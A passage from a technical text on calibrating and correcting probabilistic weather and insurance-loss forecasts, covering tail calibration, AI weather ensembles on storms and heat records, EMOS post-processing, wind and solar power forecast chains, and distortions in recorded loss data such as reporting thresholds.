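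The choice of threshold is a compromise, because a higher threshold leaves fewer losses for judging the forecasts. If 20 forecasts each give a 20% chance of a loss above 10 million euros, four such losses are expected, and six would make the ratio of observed to expected losses 1.5. With independent storms, six or more would occur about 20% of the time even if the forecasts were calibrated.

There is far more data for daily temperatures over global land. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues compared heat forecasts for 2022 with the record highs from 1979 to 2017. Three days ahead, the occurrence ratio for new records was 1.48 for ECMWF's physical ensemble and about 0.97 for WeatherNext 2, a Google ensemble based on FGN. After post-processing with EMOS, the physical ensemble's ratio was 0.72, meaning it forecast about 39% more records than occurred.

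They also report that 39% to 45% of the records were above every member of the physical ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 9% to 16% for the post-processed ensemble. Post-processing looks as good as the AI model on this measure, but only because the measure ignores days without a record, and so doesn't penalise the post-processed ensemble for its false alarms. The occurrence ratio does penalise them, because it uses every day.

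### Training a forecast for its tail

In 2025, Wessel and colleagues tried to build tail calibration into the fitting of a forecast model. They post-processed the UK Met Office's three-day wind forecasts at 124 weather stations. The usual method, EMOS fitted by minimising the CRPS, was well calibrated overall but gave too little probability to the strongest winds. They added a penalty to the CRPS for errors in tail calibration above 12.5 metres per second, a threshold that about 2.5% of observations exceed.

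| Change from ordinary EMOS | With a tail-calibration penalty | With threshold-weighted CRPS added |
|---|---|---|
| Tail calibration | 65% better | 45% better |
| Overall calibration | 187% worse | 14% worse |
| CRPS | 4.8% worse | 0.1% worse |
| Threshold-weighted CRPS | 1.2% worse | 0.1% better |

The 187% increase is so large partly because the overall calibration error was small to begin with. An error that grows from 0.010 to 0.029 is 187% worse, while one that falls from 0.200 to 0.070 is only 65% better, even though it changes by much more. Wessel and colleagues confirm that the improvement in tail calibration was larger in absolute terms. However, the forecasts with the penalty had a worse threshold-weighted CRPS, so they were better calibrated for strong winds but slightly less skilful at predicting them.

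Adding the threshold-weighted CRPS to the fitting looks like a safer choice than adding the penalty. It improved tail calibration by 45% to 49% in all three kinds of model, whereas the penalty improved it by 2% to 65%. Each of the two neural-network models was also trained 100 times with different random starts. The copies had almost the same CRPS, but their tail calibration varied widely, so choosing a network by its CRPS leaves its calibration in storms largely to chance.

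A mean wind of 12.5 metres per second is only a strong breeze, well below what usually damages roofs. Wessel and colleagues would have liked to use higher thresholds but had too little data, and there is much less data on insured losses.

### Going beyond the largest member

Estimating probabilities by counting ensemble members gives zero probability to any loss above the largest one predicted. A common remedy is to fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the members above a threshold and use it to estimate the probabilities of larger losses. These estimates depend heavily on the shape parameter ξ, which controls the tail. The Scottish fault model used the same distribution for its highest counts.

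In the first example, 6 of 51 members had predicted losses above 10 million euros. The table gives the chance of a loss above 100 million euros for three values of the shape parameter, assuming the scale of the excess is 10 million euros.

| Shape ξ | Chance of a loss above 100 million euros |
|---|---|
| 0 (exponential) | 1 in 69,000 |
| 0.2 | 1 in 1,500 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 260 |

With only six members above the threshold, the standard error of ξ is roughly 0.5, which is too large to distinguish between these shapes. The forecaster has to get ξ from another source, usually the record of past losses.

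Giving each forecast the tail shape fitted to past losses can go wrong even with a long record. In an example from Allen and colleagues, the losses in each storm have an exponential tail, but their typical size varies from storm to storm. The losses from all storms together then follow a generalised Pareto distribution with shape parameter ξ = 0.25. The ideal forecast for any single storm still has ξ = 0, because the forecaster already knows how severe that storm is likely to be. Using 0.25 would exaggerate the chance of ruinous losses in every storm.

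The method also assumes that the tail has the same shape everywhere above the threshold, including beyond the largest ensemble member. This assumption fails if a slightly stronger storm would breach a sea wall, or if policy limits cap the payments. An extrapolated probability is still better than zero, but the forecaster should show how much it changes with the shape parameter ξ.

### AI ensembles at the extremes

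Van Velthoven and colleagues tested whether AI ensembles keep their skill in conditions beyond the historical record, for which they have little or no training data. They compared four AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on forecasts of heat, cold and wind over land in 2022, made two to ten days ahead. They scored all days with the Brier score and the threshold-weighted CRPS, starting with a threshold at the local record since 1979 and raising it in steps.

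The AI models forecast heat and cold better at almost every lead time and threshold when scored against the ERA5 reanalysis, and their advantage for heat grew as the threshold rose. For wind, their advantage shrank at higher thresholds and longer lead times. The wind result matters more to storm insurers, though the test used grid cells about 165 kilometres wide, which smooth out most damaging winds. Rain may also be harder to forecast, as Almeida and colleagues found that the AI models they perturbed captured temperature extremes better than rainfall extremes.

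Van Velthoven and colleagues found that the physical ensemble forecast extreme heat records too often, while Wessel, Spuler and colleagues found that it forecast records too rarely. The difference is probably due in part to the reference data, which were ERA5 for the first study's main results and ECMWF's operational analyses for the second's. In the first study, changing the reference data alone could reverse the ranking of single-forecast models.

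Tropical cyclones are a more direct test for insurers. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026), some of whose authors work at the insurer AXA, compares AI ensembles with ECMWF's ensemble on 178 cyclones that reached hurricane strength. For 125 storms from 2021 to 2023, it uses GenCast and NVIDIA's FourCastNet 3, both trained only on ERA5. For 53 storms in 2025, it uses archived forecasts from FGN and a version of GenCast, both trained further on ECMWF's operational analyses.

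The study scored track forecasts by turning the members' storm positions into a probability map and taking the density at the observed position. FGN beat ECMWF's ensemble on about 90% of the 41 storms in 2025 that could be scored, and GenCast beat it on 78%. In the earlier period, GenCast beat it on 68% of 106 storms and FourCastNet 3 on 58%. FGN's lead over GenCast, on 61% of 41 storms, could easily be chance, and FourCastNet 3's small lead over ECMWF's ensemble is weak evidence too. The study has 26,541 member forecasts, but having only 41 storms limits what we can conclude about 2025. TCBench, another recent benchmark, found that an American physical ensemble predicted tracks better than the AI ensembles it tested, so the AI advantage may not extend to every model and season.

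Intensity forecasts were worse. In 2025, both FGN and GenCast underestimated the strongest winds at short and intermediate lead times, while the physical ensemble's average stayed within 10% of the analysis. Rank histograms of the wind around the storms showed that the AI ensembles were also too narrow at intermediate lead times, and the physical ensemble was too wide at short and intermediate lead times.

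The AI storms nevertheless reproduced the physical tendency of stronger cyclones to have lower central pressure. The rank correlation between peak wind and lowest pressure was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, close to the −0.88 in the analyses. This is reassuring for FGN because its training scores each variable separately. But because the correlation uses only ranks, it can't show whether a storm has the right wind for its pressure.

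Chalumeau and colleagues selected cyclones because they became strong, so the forecaster's dilemma applies here too. Even a perfect ensemble started early in a storm's life would on average underestimate the strength of storms that later became hurricanes. The physical ensemble was subject to the same selection in 2025 and had a much smaller bias, so selection probably doesn't explain all of the AI models' weak bias. The study can't show how often any of the models forecast a cyclone that never formed.

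When the damage curve is steep, forecasting winds that are too weak greatly lowers the predicted loss. If every gust in the ten-member storm were 10% too weak, the mean loss would fall 61%, from 8.05 to 3.11 million euros, and the forecast chance of losing more than 10 million would fall from 20% to 10%. An insurer could therefore choose the ensemble with the best storm tracks and still underestimate the mean loss by more than half.

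### How few storms carry the total

To study how much hurricane losses vary over time, Emanuel and Dixon (2026), in *Volatility in Tropical Cyclone Losses*, simulated a large set of cyclones with a physical model and used a map of property and a damage curve to estimate wind losses across the eastern United States. They stress that rare, exceptionally destructive events often dominate both the average loss and its variability, and that events rarer than once a century can contribute substantially to the long-term total. Historical records are almost never long enough to measure such events.

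The number of cyclones in a year explained relatively little of the variation in losses. The storms' weather and the uneven distribution of property along the coast mattered much more. A forecast can therefore have the right number of storms and still be nearly useless for predicting losses. A small error in where one storm lands can determine whether the forecast shows it hitting a city, so the AI models' better tracks are valuable even though the winds they predict are too weak.

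Emanuel and Dixon found that the tails of the loss distributions were nearly exponential. This contradicts the older view, given in Resources' *Are Catastrophes Insurable*, that hurricane damage is fat-tailed. The article cites Katrina's 84 billion dollars of damage, more than twice that of the second-costliest hurricane at the time. With a fat tail, the expected further loss grows with the loss already reached, whereas with an exponential tail it stays the same. Two storms are too few to determine the shape of the tail, but Emanuel and Dixon's result depends on the damage curve and property map as well as the simulated weather.

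If annual losses followed an exponential distribution, the worst ten years in a century would account for about a third of the total. With ξ of 0.5, they would account for more than half. Real losses are probably more concentrated than an exponential distribution implies, since many years have hardly any hurricane damage. Over ten years of forecasts, the average score in euros may therefore depend mainly on one or two storms.

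Emanuel and Dixon recommend physical simulation because the records are too short. An insurer can use simulated storms to estimate how much its losses will vary and how many years of records a test would need. Simulated storms can't replace the test, because they have no recorded losses to compare with a forecast.

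## Where to correct bias and spread

In the ten-member storm, forecasting gusts 10% too weak lowered the mean predicted loss by 61%. Forecasters with enough past forecasts therefore usually correct an ensemble before relying on its predicted losses. They can correct the weather, the losses, or both. They can also fit the impact model to forecast weather instead of analysed weather, so that the fitted relation accounts for the forecast errors.

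| Where the correction goes | Records it needs | What it leaves uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | Past forecasts and the weather that followed | Errors in the impact model |
| Losses | Past forecasts and recorded losses | Damaging storms that the members keep below the damage threshold |
| Both | All of these | Little, if the records are long enough |
| Impact model fitted to forecast weather | Past forecasts and recorded losses | Forecasts at other lead times or from other weather models |

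### Regression on the ensemble mean and variance

Tilmann Gneiting and colleagues published ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), the correction method mentioned earlier, in 2005. Its basic form is a normal distribution whose mean and variance depend on the ensemble mean x̄ and the ensemble variance S²:

Y ~ N(a + b·x̄, c + d·S²).

The parameters a and b remove the bias. The parameter c is the constant part of the error variance, and d rescales the ensemble variance. If the spread is unrelated to the size of the errors, the fit sets d close to zero and every forecast gets nearly the same width. If the forecasts have no skill, b also goes to zero and the result is the long-run distribution.

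Suppose a fit for gusts gives a = −1, b = 1.1, c = 2 and d = 1.5. An ensemble with a mean of 30 metres per second and a spread of 2 becomes a normal distribution with a mean of 32 and a standard deviation of 2.8. If the spread is 4, the standard deviation becomes 5.1.

To find the four parameters, an optimiser searches for the values with the lowest mean CRPS over a set of past forecasts. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the CRPS has an exact formula:

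CRPS = σ × [z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π], with z = (y − μ)/σ,

where Φ and φ are the standard normal cumulative distribution and density. Suppose the gust turns out 3 metres per second above the forecast mean. The score is 2.44 if σ is 1, 1.82 if it is 2.8, and 1.99 if it is 6. Over many days, these penalties push the width towards the typical size of the errors.

Wind speed can't be negative, so forecasters usually cut the normal distribution off at zero. A loss distribution needs a separate probability of exactly zero loss. It also makes sense to work with logarithms, as in the comparison of spread and error.

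The larger difficulty with correcting losses is the shortage of data. Kocsis and Baran fitted EMOS separately for each weather station and lead time, using the previous 60 days. With 30 days, the fits became unstable at lead times beyond ten days. Even with 60, a few very strong winds could produce absurd parameters, and they had to add a penalty on large values. Sixty days of an insurer's losses may contain one storm or none, so the insurer has to pool many years and districts to correct them.

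### Widening each member

Kernel dressing keeps the members and puts a small distribution, the kernel, around each one. The forecast is the average of the kernels:

F(x) = (1/M) × Σ Φ((x − a − b·xᵢ)/h),

where h is the width of each kernel. Baran and Baran (2021), in *Calibration of wind speed ensemble forecasts for power generation*, mention a version from 2009 for the wind at turbine height, with normal kernels cut off at zero. Unlike EMOS, kernel dressing can keep two separate peaks when half the members have a storm and half don't.

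The variance of a dressed ensemble is b² times the variance of the members, plus h², where b scales the members and h² is the variance of the kernel. If b is 1, dressing can only widen an ensemble, so it suits underdispersed ones. The kernel should supply only the missing variance. Suppose b is 1, the members have a variance of 4, and the ensemble mean has a mean squared error of 9. Then h² should be 5. Setting h² to the mean squared error of single members instead gives 9 + 4 = 13 and a total variance of 17, nearly twice the mean squared error of 9, because it counts the members' spread twice.

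The formula is the same as the one for adding damage uncertainty to each member, but here the kernel represents weather uncertainty missing from the ensemble rather than the scatter of losses when the weather is known.

### Wind power in Sweden

Phipps and colleagues tested the options for wind power up to 24 hours ahead. They used ECMWF's ensemble and recorded output from two Swedish bidding zones, which are areas of the electricity market that can have different prices. For Sweden, they fitted the power models to data from 2015–2017 and scored the forecasts from January 2018 to August 2019. They also built a benchmark from simulated output for two German wind parks, a 130-megawatt onshore park and a 400-megawatt offshore park.

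Their main power models were a linear regression and a random forest, which averages 500 decision trees. Both used wind, temperature, pressure, the season and the power output 24 hours earlier. They fitted both models to ERA5 reanalysis weather, then ran them on each ensemble member. They compared no correction with EMOS on the weather, on the power forecasts, and on both. For power, they refitted EMOS every day on the previous 40 days. After correcting the weather, they drew as many values from each corrected distribution as there were members.

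The table gives the mean CRPS in megawatts for the random forest, averaged over lead times. Average output was 671 megawatts in zone 3 and 448 in zone 4.

| Correction | Zone 3 | Zone 4 | Onshore benchmark | Offshore benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6 | 43.6 | 5.21 | 23.8 |
| Weather only | 82.5 | 43.4 | 5.03 | 23.8 |
| Power only | 54.1 | 41.1 | 4.87 | 22.4 |
| Both | 53.6 | 40.9 | 4.89 | 23.1 |

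Correcting the power improved the score by 27% in zone 3 and by about 6% in the other three cases. Correcting only the weather made the forecasts 11% worse in zone 3 and changed little elsewhere. With the linear regression, correcting the power improved the score by 24% in zone 3 and 15% in zone 4. A second regression and a small neural network gave similar results, except that correcting only the weather helped the neural network on the benchmark. Phipps and colleagues recommend correcting only the power, because it does about as well as correcting both and takes a single step however many weather variables the model uses.

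For the onshore benchmark at 12 hours, the raw wind forecasts were too high and slightly underdispersed. EMOS largely corrected both problems, leaving the PIT histograms almost flat, but the power forecasts made from the corrected weather were about as underdispersed as before.

Phipps and colleagues suggest that correcting only the weather ignores biases in the power model, and that a model fitted to past weather isn't designed to pass on uncertainty. The second problem is largely the familiar one of leaving out damage uncertainty, since each of their power models gives a single output for each member's weather. Applying EMOS to the power forecasts adds the missing scatter through the parameter c.

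The power model's bias probably also changed over time. The Swedish figures are raw output, so they include the growth in turbine capacity, and a model fitted to 2015–2017 would tend to forecast too little for 2019. A correction refitted every day on recent output can follow that growth, but a weather correction can't. The model's low bias may also explain why more accurate weather forecasts made the zone 3 power forecasts worse. If the raw wind forecasts there were too strong, as they were in the benchmark, they partly offset that bias, and correcting them removed the offset.

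### Solar power and the missing scatter

The contrast is even stronger for solar power. Horat, Klerings and Lerch (2024), in *Improving Model Chain Approaches for Probabilistic Solar Energy Forecasting*, forecast the output of a solar plant in southern California one day ahead. Only 31% of the daytime observations of sunlight fell inside the ensemble's 96% interval. Correcting the sunlight forecasts improved their CRPS by up to 25%, but the CRPS of the power forecasts by at most 7%. Correcting the power forecasts improved their CRPS by up to 57%, and correcting the sunlight forecasts as well gave no further improvement.

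Most of the gain came from removing a bias that changed during the day. The uncorrected power forecasts were too high in the morning and too low in the afternoon. EMOS had a CRPS of 0.56 with one set of parameters for all hours and 0.31 with separate parameters for each hour. The "observed" power also came from a simulation, so part of the correction reflects the difference between two power models. The 57% figure is therefore a poor guide to the gain at a plant with measured output. The general finding has held up elsewhere, and *Post-processing of ensemble photovoltaic power forecasts with distributional and quantile regression methods* (2025) describes correcting the power as the most promising strategy in research on both solar and wind.

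### Where correcting the weather helped

The Swedish results show that improving wind forecasts doesn't automatically improve power forecasts. Baran and Baran write that more reliable wind forecasts "obviously" give more reliable power forecasts, but they scored only the wind forecasts. In their tests at three Hungarian wind farms, correcting forecasts of the wind 100 metres above the ground improved their CRPS by 9% to 11%.

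Correcting the weather forecast can improve the forecasts built on it when the weather is the main source of error. For the German storm losses, correcting the ensemble members' gusts gained one to two days of lead time. Towler, Stovern and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing and Evaluating National Water Model Ensemble Streamflow Predictions*, corrected rainfall forecasts for Northern California and ran them through the US National Water Model. The correction improved the spread and accuracy of the river forecasts and reduced their tendency to be too low. The test covered one extremely wet year.

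The two approaches should also perform similarly when the outcome is calculated exactly from the weather, because the formula adds no scatter or bias of its own to correct afterwards. *Statistical post-processing of heat index ensemble forecasts* (2020) compares them for two measures of heat stress, each calculated from temperature and dew point. Correcting the index directly was best, but correcting temperature and dew point jointly was very close behind.

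Valdez, Anctil and Ramos (2022) show in *Choosing between post-processing precipitation forecasts or chaining several uncertainty quantification tools* how the gain from correcting rainfall forecasts depends on the rest of the forecasting chain. They corrected ECMWF's rainfall ensemble for 30 river catchments in Quebec and fed it to four systems for forecasting river flow. The systems differed in whether they also accounted for uncertainty about how wet the catchment was at the start and about which hydrological model was right.

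| Uncertainties included | Gain in river flow CRPS, day 1 | Gain in river flow CRPS, day 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Rainfall | 14% | 6% |
| Rainfall, starting state | 19% | 10% |
| Rainfall, choice of model | 2% | 6% |
| All three | 1% | 3% |

Some of the gain in the simpler systems came from one error offsetting another. The corrected rainfall was too widely spread on the first day, and Valdez and colleagues explain that this made up for a lack of spread in the system with the starting state. Correcting the weather can therefore improve a loss forecast by compensating for missing damage uncertainty, but it is better to add that uncertainty directly.

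A correction applied only to the losses can't recover storms that the raw forecast puts below the damage threshold. Suppose every member's gust is 5 metres per second too weak. On a day when the members range from 20 to 24 metres per second, the correct range is 25 to 29, with losses of up to 0.64 million euros. But all the raw members are below 25, so they give no loss, as on a calm day. A correction that uses only the forecast losses gets the same input on both days and must return the same forecast. Valdez and colleagues give the same warning about rainfall forecasts that are too low to reach a flood threshold.

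An insurer should usually correct the weather first, because weather observations arrive every day while damaging storms are rare. A wind farm operator records output continuously, so it can refit a correction to its power forecasts every day, and the Swedish result is good evidence that it should.

### Analysed or forecast weather

An impact model fitted to analysed weather estimates how much damage a given gust does. That relation doesn't depend on who forecast the gust or how far ahead. Phipps and colleagues used reanalysis weather to keep the biases of past forecasts out of the power model.

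An impact model fitted to forecasts estimates the damage that follows a forecast of a given gust. Because forecasts are sometimes wrong, the model's damage curve is a blurred version of the true one. Suppose the ensemble mean's errors always have the same distribution as the ten members' deviations from their mean in the example storm. The table shows the average loss, in millions of euros, that each kind of fit would then give.

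| Gust (m/s) | Fitted to analysed gusts | Fitted to the ensemble mean gust |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 2.44 |
| 30 | 1.25 | 8.05 |
| 43 | 58.32 | 78.51 |

The second curve no longer has a damage threshold, because a forecast of 25 metres per second is sometimes followed by a gust of 38. Between 30 and 43 metres per second, the first curve rises 47-fold and the second about tenfold. Forecast errors grow with lead time, which flattens the second curve, so it needs refitting for each lead time and whenever the weather service changes its model.

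Fitting losses to single members flattens the relation between gust and loss, even if it is a straight line. A member well above normal is partly an accident of sampling, so the actual gust tends to be closer to normal. Suppose the ensemble is perfect, the logarithm of the loss rises by 0.3 for each extra metre per second of gust, and gusts have a variance of 25 over the days in the record. If the weather uncertainty has a variance of 1 at one day ahead, 9 at three days and 16 at five days, fits to single members give slopes of 0.29, 0.19 and 0.11 respectively.

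For a forecast at one fixed lead time, fitting the model to forecasts can still work very well. Horat and colleagues trained a neural network to predict solar power directly from the mean and spread of the sunlight forecasts, along with temperature and wind. Its CRPS was 0.298, close to the 0.294 of the best version with a physical power model and a correction. De Vilmarest, Dumas and Thorey (2026), in *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models*, forecast French electricity demand from several providers' weather forecasts and used the disagreement between them as information about uncertainty, which helped particularly with the extreme quantiles. Both methods use the ensemble's spread as an input and run the model once.

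### Counting the weather error twice

Fitting an impact model to forecasts and then running it on every ensemble member is a mistake. The fitted curve already includes the effect of forecast errors on the mean loss, and averaging over the members adds that effect again. In the table of fitted curves, the forecast-based curve gives 8.05 million euros at a gust of 30 metres per second, which is the correct mean loss for the ten-member storm. Running that curve on each of the ten members and averaging gives 15.3 million.

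The same problem affects the width of the forecast. In the straight-line example at three days ahead, we assume that the log loss scatters around the true relation with a variance of 0.5, and that the ensemble is perfect and large. The ensemble mean varies from day to day with a variance of 16, and the actual gust varies around that mean with a variance of 9. The table compares the average forecast variance of the log loss with the resulting mean squared error.

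| Impact model fitted to | Run on | Forecast variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysed gusts | Ensemble mean, once | 0.50 | 1.31 |
| Analysed gusts | Every member | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| Ensemble mean gusts | Ensemble mean, once | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| Ensemble mean gusts | Every member | 2.12 | 1.31 |
| Single members' gusts | Every member | 2.16 | 1.50 |

The second and third rows include the weather uncertainty once, through either the members or the residual scatter of the fit. The fourth row includes it both ways, so only about 10% of losses fall outside the forecast's 80% interval, when 20% should. The last row also includes it twice, and its flattened slope makes the central forecast worse.

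Double counting can also happen when the fitting uses no forecasts. Forecasts from Valdez and colleagues' most complete system were too widely spread on the first day. The researchers attribute this to the system's method for estimating the starting state, which already captures some of the uncertainty about the hydrological model, so running seven models added that uncertainty again. Correcting the rainfall made the system's first-day reliability 6% worse.

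An insurer could easily make this mistake by buying a damage model that its developer fitted to archived forecasts, connecting it to an ensemble and simulating the developer's residual scatter around each member. The insurer should first ask which weather data the developer used to fit the model.

### Averaging forecasts that are already calibrated

The last row of the table is an example of a general result. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) proved that a weighted average of different calibrated forecast distributions is overdispersed. The PIT of the averaged forecast is the same weighted average of the individual PITs. Each calibrated forecast has a PIT that is uniform between 0 and 1, with a variance of 1/12. The average of these PITs has a smaller variance unless they are all identical, so its values cluster in the middle of the histogram.

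Suppose the log loss is the sum of a wind effect, a soil effect and chance, all independent and each with a variance of 1. One forecaster knows the wind effect and the other the soil effect, and each issues a calibrated distribution with a variance of 2. The average of the two distributions has an expected variance of 2.5, because it includes their disagreement. Its mean uses both sources of information, so the mean squared error is only 1.5, and the averaged distribution is too wide. Averaging the quantiles instead can reduce the excess variance without removing it. In an example with three forecasts in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024), averaging the distributions gives an expected variance of 4.17 and averaging the quantiles gives 3.5, while the mean squared error is 2.83.

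The mixture formula also averages one loss distribution per member, but the theorem doesn't apply to it when the impact model is fitted to analysed weather. Each member's distribution then gives the losses to expect if that member's weather occurs. It is too narrow to be a calibrated forecast by itself, and averaging adds the missing weather uncertainty. If the impact model is instead fitted to single members, each member's distribution is a calibrated forecast, and the theorem guarantees that the average of these forecasts is too wide.

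Gneiting and Ranjan note that averaging often works well in practice because the individual forecasts tend to be too narrow. For other cases, they examine a beta-transformed average, which applies the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution to the averaged probability. Fitting the beta distribution's two parameters to past outcomes can narrow or widen the forecast.

### Correcting and blending AI ensembles

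Kocsis and Baran found a gap of about 4% in CRPS between ECMWF's raw physical and AI ensembles. After correction with EMOS, the physical ensemble was significantly better only up to four days ahead and at 15 days, and the two did not differ significantly from day 5 to day 12. Both raw ensembles scored worse than a simple reference made from each station's last 50 observations, but the corrected ones beat it significantly for 11 days. For forecasting wind at a particular place, correcting the ensembles mattered far more than choosing between them.

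Those results are from 79 days in autumn 2025. For the 95% quantile corrected by quantile regression, the physical ensemble stayed significantly better for about six days, so the two are less interchangeable in strong winds, which matter most for losses.

Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend*, combined ECMWF's AI ensemble with the UK Met Office's fine-scale physical ensemble, giving 80% of the weight to whichever was better at each lead time. The blend beat both ensembles for temperature at more than 100 British sites, from one to five days ahead, and results for wind speed were similar. They chose the better ensemble using scores from the test period, which slightly overstates the blend's skill.

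They explain the gain with an exact formula. For forecasts F₁, …, Fₙ with weights w₁, …, wₙ,

CRPS of the blend = Σ wᵢ CRPSᵢ − Σ wᵢwⱼCᵢⱼ,

where the second sum runs over all pairs and Cᵢⱼ is the squared difference between two forecast distributions, integrated over all values. The blend therefore never scores worse than the weighted average of its parts, and it gains most when they disagree. At two days, disagreement lowered the CRPS by about 12% for the Met Office ensemble with ECMWF's AI ensemble, and by about 9% for ECMWF's two ensembles together. ECMWF's AI model learned from reanalyses made with the physical one, so the two probably share some errors.

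Correcting the forecasts before blending improved the result, and applying EMOS again to the blend improved it further, mainly at short lead times. This agrees with the theorem on averaging, which implies that a blend of corrected forecasts needs its own correction. An insurer can likewise correct the weather ensembles, blend them and correct the blend. The insurer must then reorder the values to restore their spatial pattern before running the impact model.

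### When the weather model changes

ECMWF upgraded both its ensembles on 12 May 2026, so corrections fitted to the earlier versions may no longer suit them. A weather correction with a 60-day training window would be fitted only to the new versions by the end of July, even for 15-day forecasts. An impact model fitted to analysed weather needs no change. But an insurer that corrects losses, or that fitted its impact model to the old forecasts, would have to wait years for enough storms to refit.

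The alternative is to run the new weather model on past storms and refit the impact model to those forecasts. AI weather models need little enough computation to make this practical. But a model's forecasts for years in its training data will be more accurate than its forecasts of new storms, so an impact model refitted to them would have too little scatter. Only storms from after the training period avoid this problem, and there are few of them for a recent AI model.

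A damage curve fitted to ERA5 gusts compensates for ERA5's underestimate of storm gusts, so it will overestimate losses if the insurer corrects the new ensemble towards gusts measured at weather stations. Correcting towards ERA5 keeps the ensemble consistent with the curve. Phipps and colleagues did this by using ERA5 for both their power models and their weather correction. To check the switch to the new ensemble, the insurer can run the impact model on the old and new ensembles side by side for a few months and compare both with the losses modelled from ERA5 weather. This test needs no claims data, but it won't test storm losses if the season is quiet.

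## Recorded losses as a yardstick

The tests described so far treat the recorded loss as the truth, but a claims file, an industry total or a government estimate covers only part of the damage, often arrives late, and can change for months. A forecaster who only compares forecasts with such a record can't tell whether a mismatch comes from an error in the forecasts or in the record.

### What the records leave out

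Insurers' records leave out much of the damage. *Revealed*, an insurance news report (Bolivar, 2026), cites estimates that only about 25% of Europe's losses from natural catastrophes have been insured. The share varies between events. Insurance covered 13 of the 51 billion euros lost in the 2021 Ahr valley floods (25%), but up to 4.5 of the 11 billion lost in the 2024 Valencia floods (41%). A forecaster who predicts total damage could correct for a constant insured share, but a share that varies between 25% and 41% makes the comparison with insured losses wrong by up to a factor of 1.6, however good the forecast is.

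Deductibles hide further losses. Yu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From extreme weather to agricultural consequences with agentic AI*, fitted a crop-loss model for Florida to federal crop insurance records, and worked backwards from each payout to the loss in the field. If the deductible is a fraction δ of the crop's expected value and the crop loses a fraction d, the insurer pays

max(0, d − δ) / (1 − δ)

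of the most the policy can pay. With a deductible of 30%, a payout of 20% therefore implies a loss of 44%. A payout of zero could mean any loss up to 30%, and Yu and colleagues count it as no loss.

Their calculation also assumes that all the farms covered by one record lost the same fraction of their crop. Suppose half the farms lost 60% and the other half lost nothing. The true average loss is 30%, but the average payout is 21%, which the calculation converts to a loss of 45%. The error arises because the payout is a convex function of the loss, so when losses differ between farms, the average payout can exceed the payout for the average loss.

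Claims can also carry the wrong date. Suppose a storm crosses the coast on Thursday night, and a forecaster correctly predicts 10 million euros of damage on Thursday and none on Friday. Some owners discover their damage in the morning, so the insurer records 6 million on Thursday and 4 million on Friday. A daily test then shows an error of 4 million on each day, even though the forecast was perfect. Comparing total forecasts and claims over several days removes the error, provided that the forecaster chooses the periods before seeing the claims.

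Longer periods can combine the losses from separate storms, though. Bolivar's figure for Dudley, Eunice and Franklin, a series of storms in the 2021/22 season, is a single loss of 3.85 billion euros, which can't be used to judge a forecast for Eunice alone.

*Assessing present and future risk of water damage* notes that claims data may not separate river floods from floods caused directly by rain. Someone testing a river-flood model against data that mixes the two would count rain damage as model error, even though the model wasn't designed to predict it. In Norway, a national pool covers river floods and private insurers cover rain damage, so neither set of claims alone records all flooding.

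Recorded totals also change after the event. Windstorm Goretti struck south-west England, northern France and Belgium on 8 and 9 January 2026. PERILS estimated the insured loss at 467 million euros six weeks later, then raised it to 479 million and scheduled a further update for July. That 2.6% rise is much smaller than the uncertainty of a damage curve. Other records take much longer to appear. According to Yu and colleagues, the preliminary official estimate of Florida's farm losses from Hurricane Milton came ten weeks after landfall and the final one after about ten months. If totals tend to grow, forecasts for the newest storms will seem too high, so a forecaster should use totals of the same age for every storm, for example those recorded one year after each.

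### How a reporting threshold distorts a calibration test

PERILS now records a windstorm only if it causes insured losses above 300 million euros in one country or 500 million across Europe. Goretti's total of 479 million is below the European threshold, so the storm must have caused losses above 300 million in one country. If the same total had been split evenly among the three countries, the record would not include Goretti.

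This invented example shows how a recording threshold affects a test of perfectly calibrated forecasts. Three kinds of storm are equally common, and the forecast for each is a lognormal distribution in which the logarithm of the loss has a standard deviation of 1. The record includes only losses above 200 million euros.

| Forecast median | Forecast mean | Chance that the record includes the storm | Mean of the recorded losses | Mean if missing storms count as zero |
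|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 82 | 8% | 348 | 29 |
| 200 | 330 | 50% | 555 | 277 |
| 800 | 1,319 | 92% | 1,426 | 1,308 |

Among the recorded storms alone, losses from the weakest kind average more than four times the forecast. Across all three kinds, 72% of recorded losses are above the forecast median and 19% above the forecast 90% quantile, so the forecasts look much too low. Entering every missing storm as a zero instead makes the forecasts look too high, again mainly for the weaker storms.

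Analysts can make the comparison fair in two ways. An analyst who has only the recorded storms can restrict each forecast to losses above the threshold, using the conditional PIT from the calibration tests. An analyst who has kept every forecast can apply the reporting rule to both sides, setting forecast losses below the threshold to zero and treating storms missing from the record as zero losses. The second method is better where possible, because it also counts forecasts of large losses that did not occur.

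The calculation is harder when the threshold applies to a different total from the one being tested. For example, whether the record included Goretti's loss in Belgium depended on the damage in France. An analyst testing Belgian forecasts can keep only the ensemble members whose national or European totals pass the PERILS thresholds, then rank the recorded Belgian loss among them. The members' losses need to include damage uncertainty, or the analyst will discard some members that should count.

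The older PERILS records start at losses of 200 million euros and the newer thresholds are higher, which also makes the average recorded storm costlier even if the weather and the buildings stay the same. Applying the newer thresholds to the whole record avoids this but removes some storms from a short list.

### Testing the forecast in three steps

The difference between forecast and recorded losses combines errors in the weather forecast, the impact model and the record. Morse, Doblas-Reyes and colleagues (2005), in *A forecast quality assessment…*, proposed separating these errors by testing in three tiers. They were forecasting malaria, but their scheme works for any impact model.

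| Tier | Comparison | What it tests | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecast weather with observed weather | The weather forecast | Whether its errors matter for losses |
| 2 | Modelled loss from forecast weather with modelled loss from observed weather | The weather forecast, weighted by its effect on losses | Errors in the impact model, which affect both sides |
| 3 | Modelled loss from forecast weather with recorded loss | The whole forecast | Which part is at fault |

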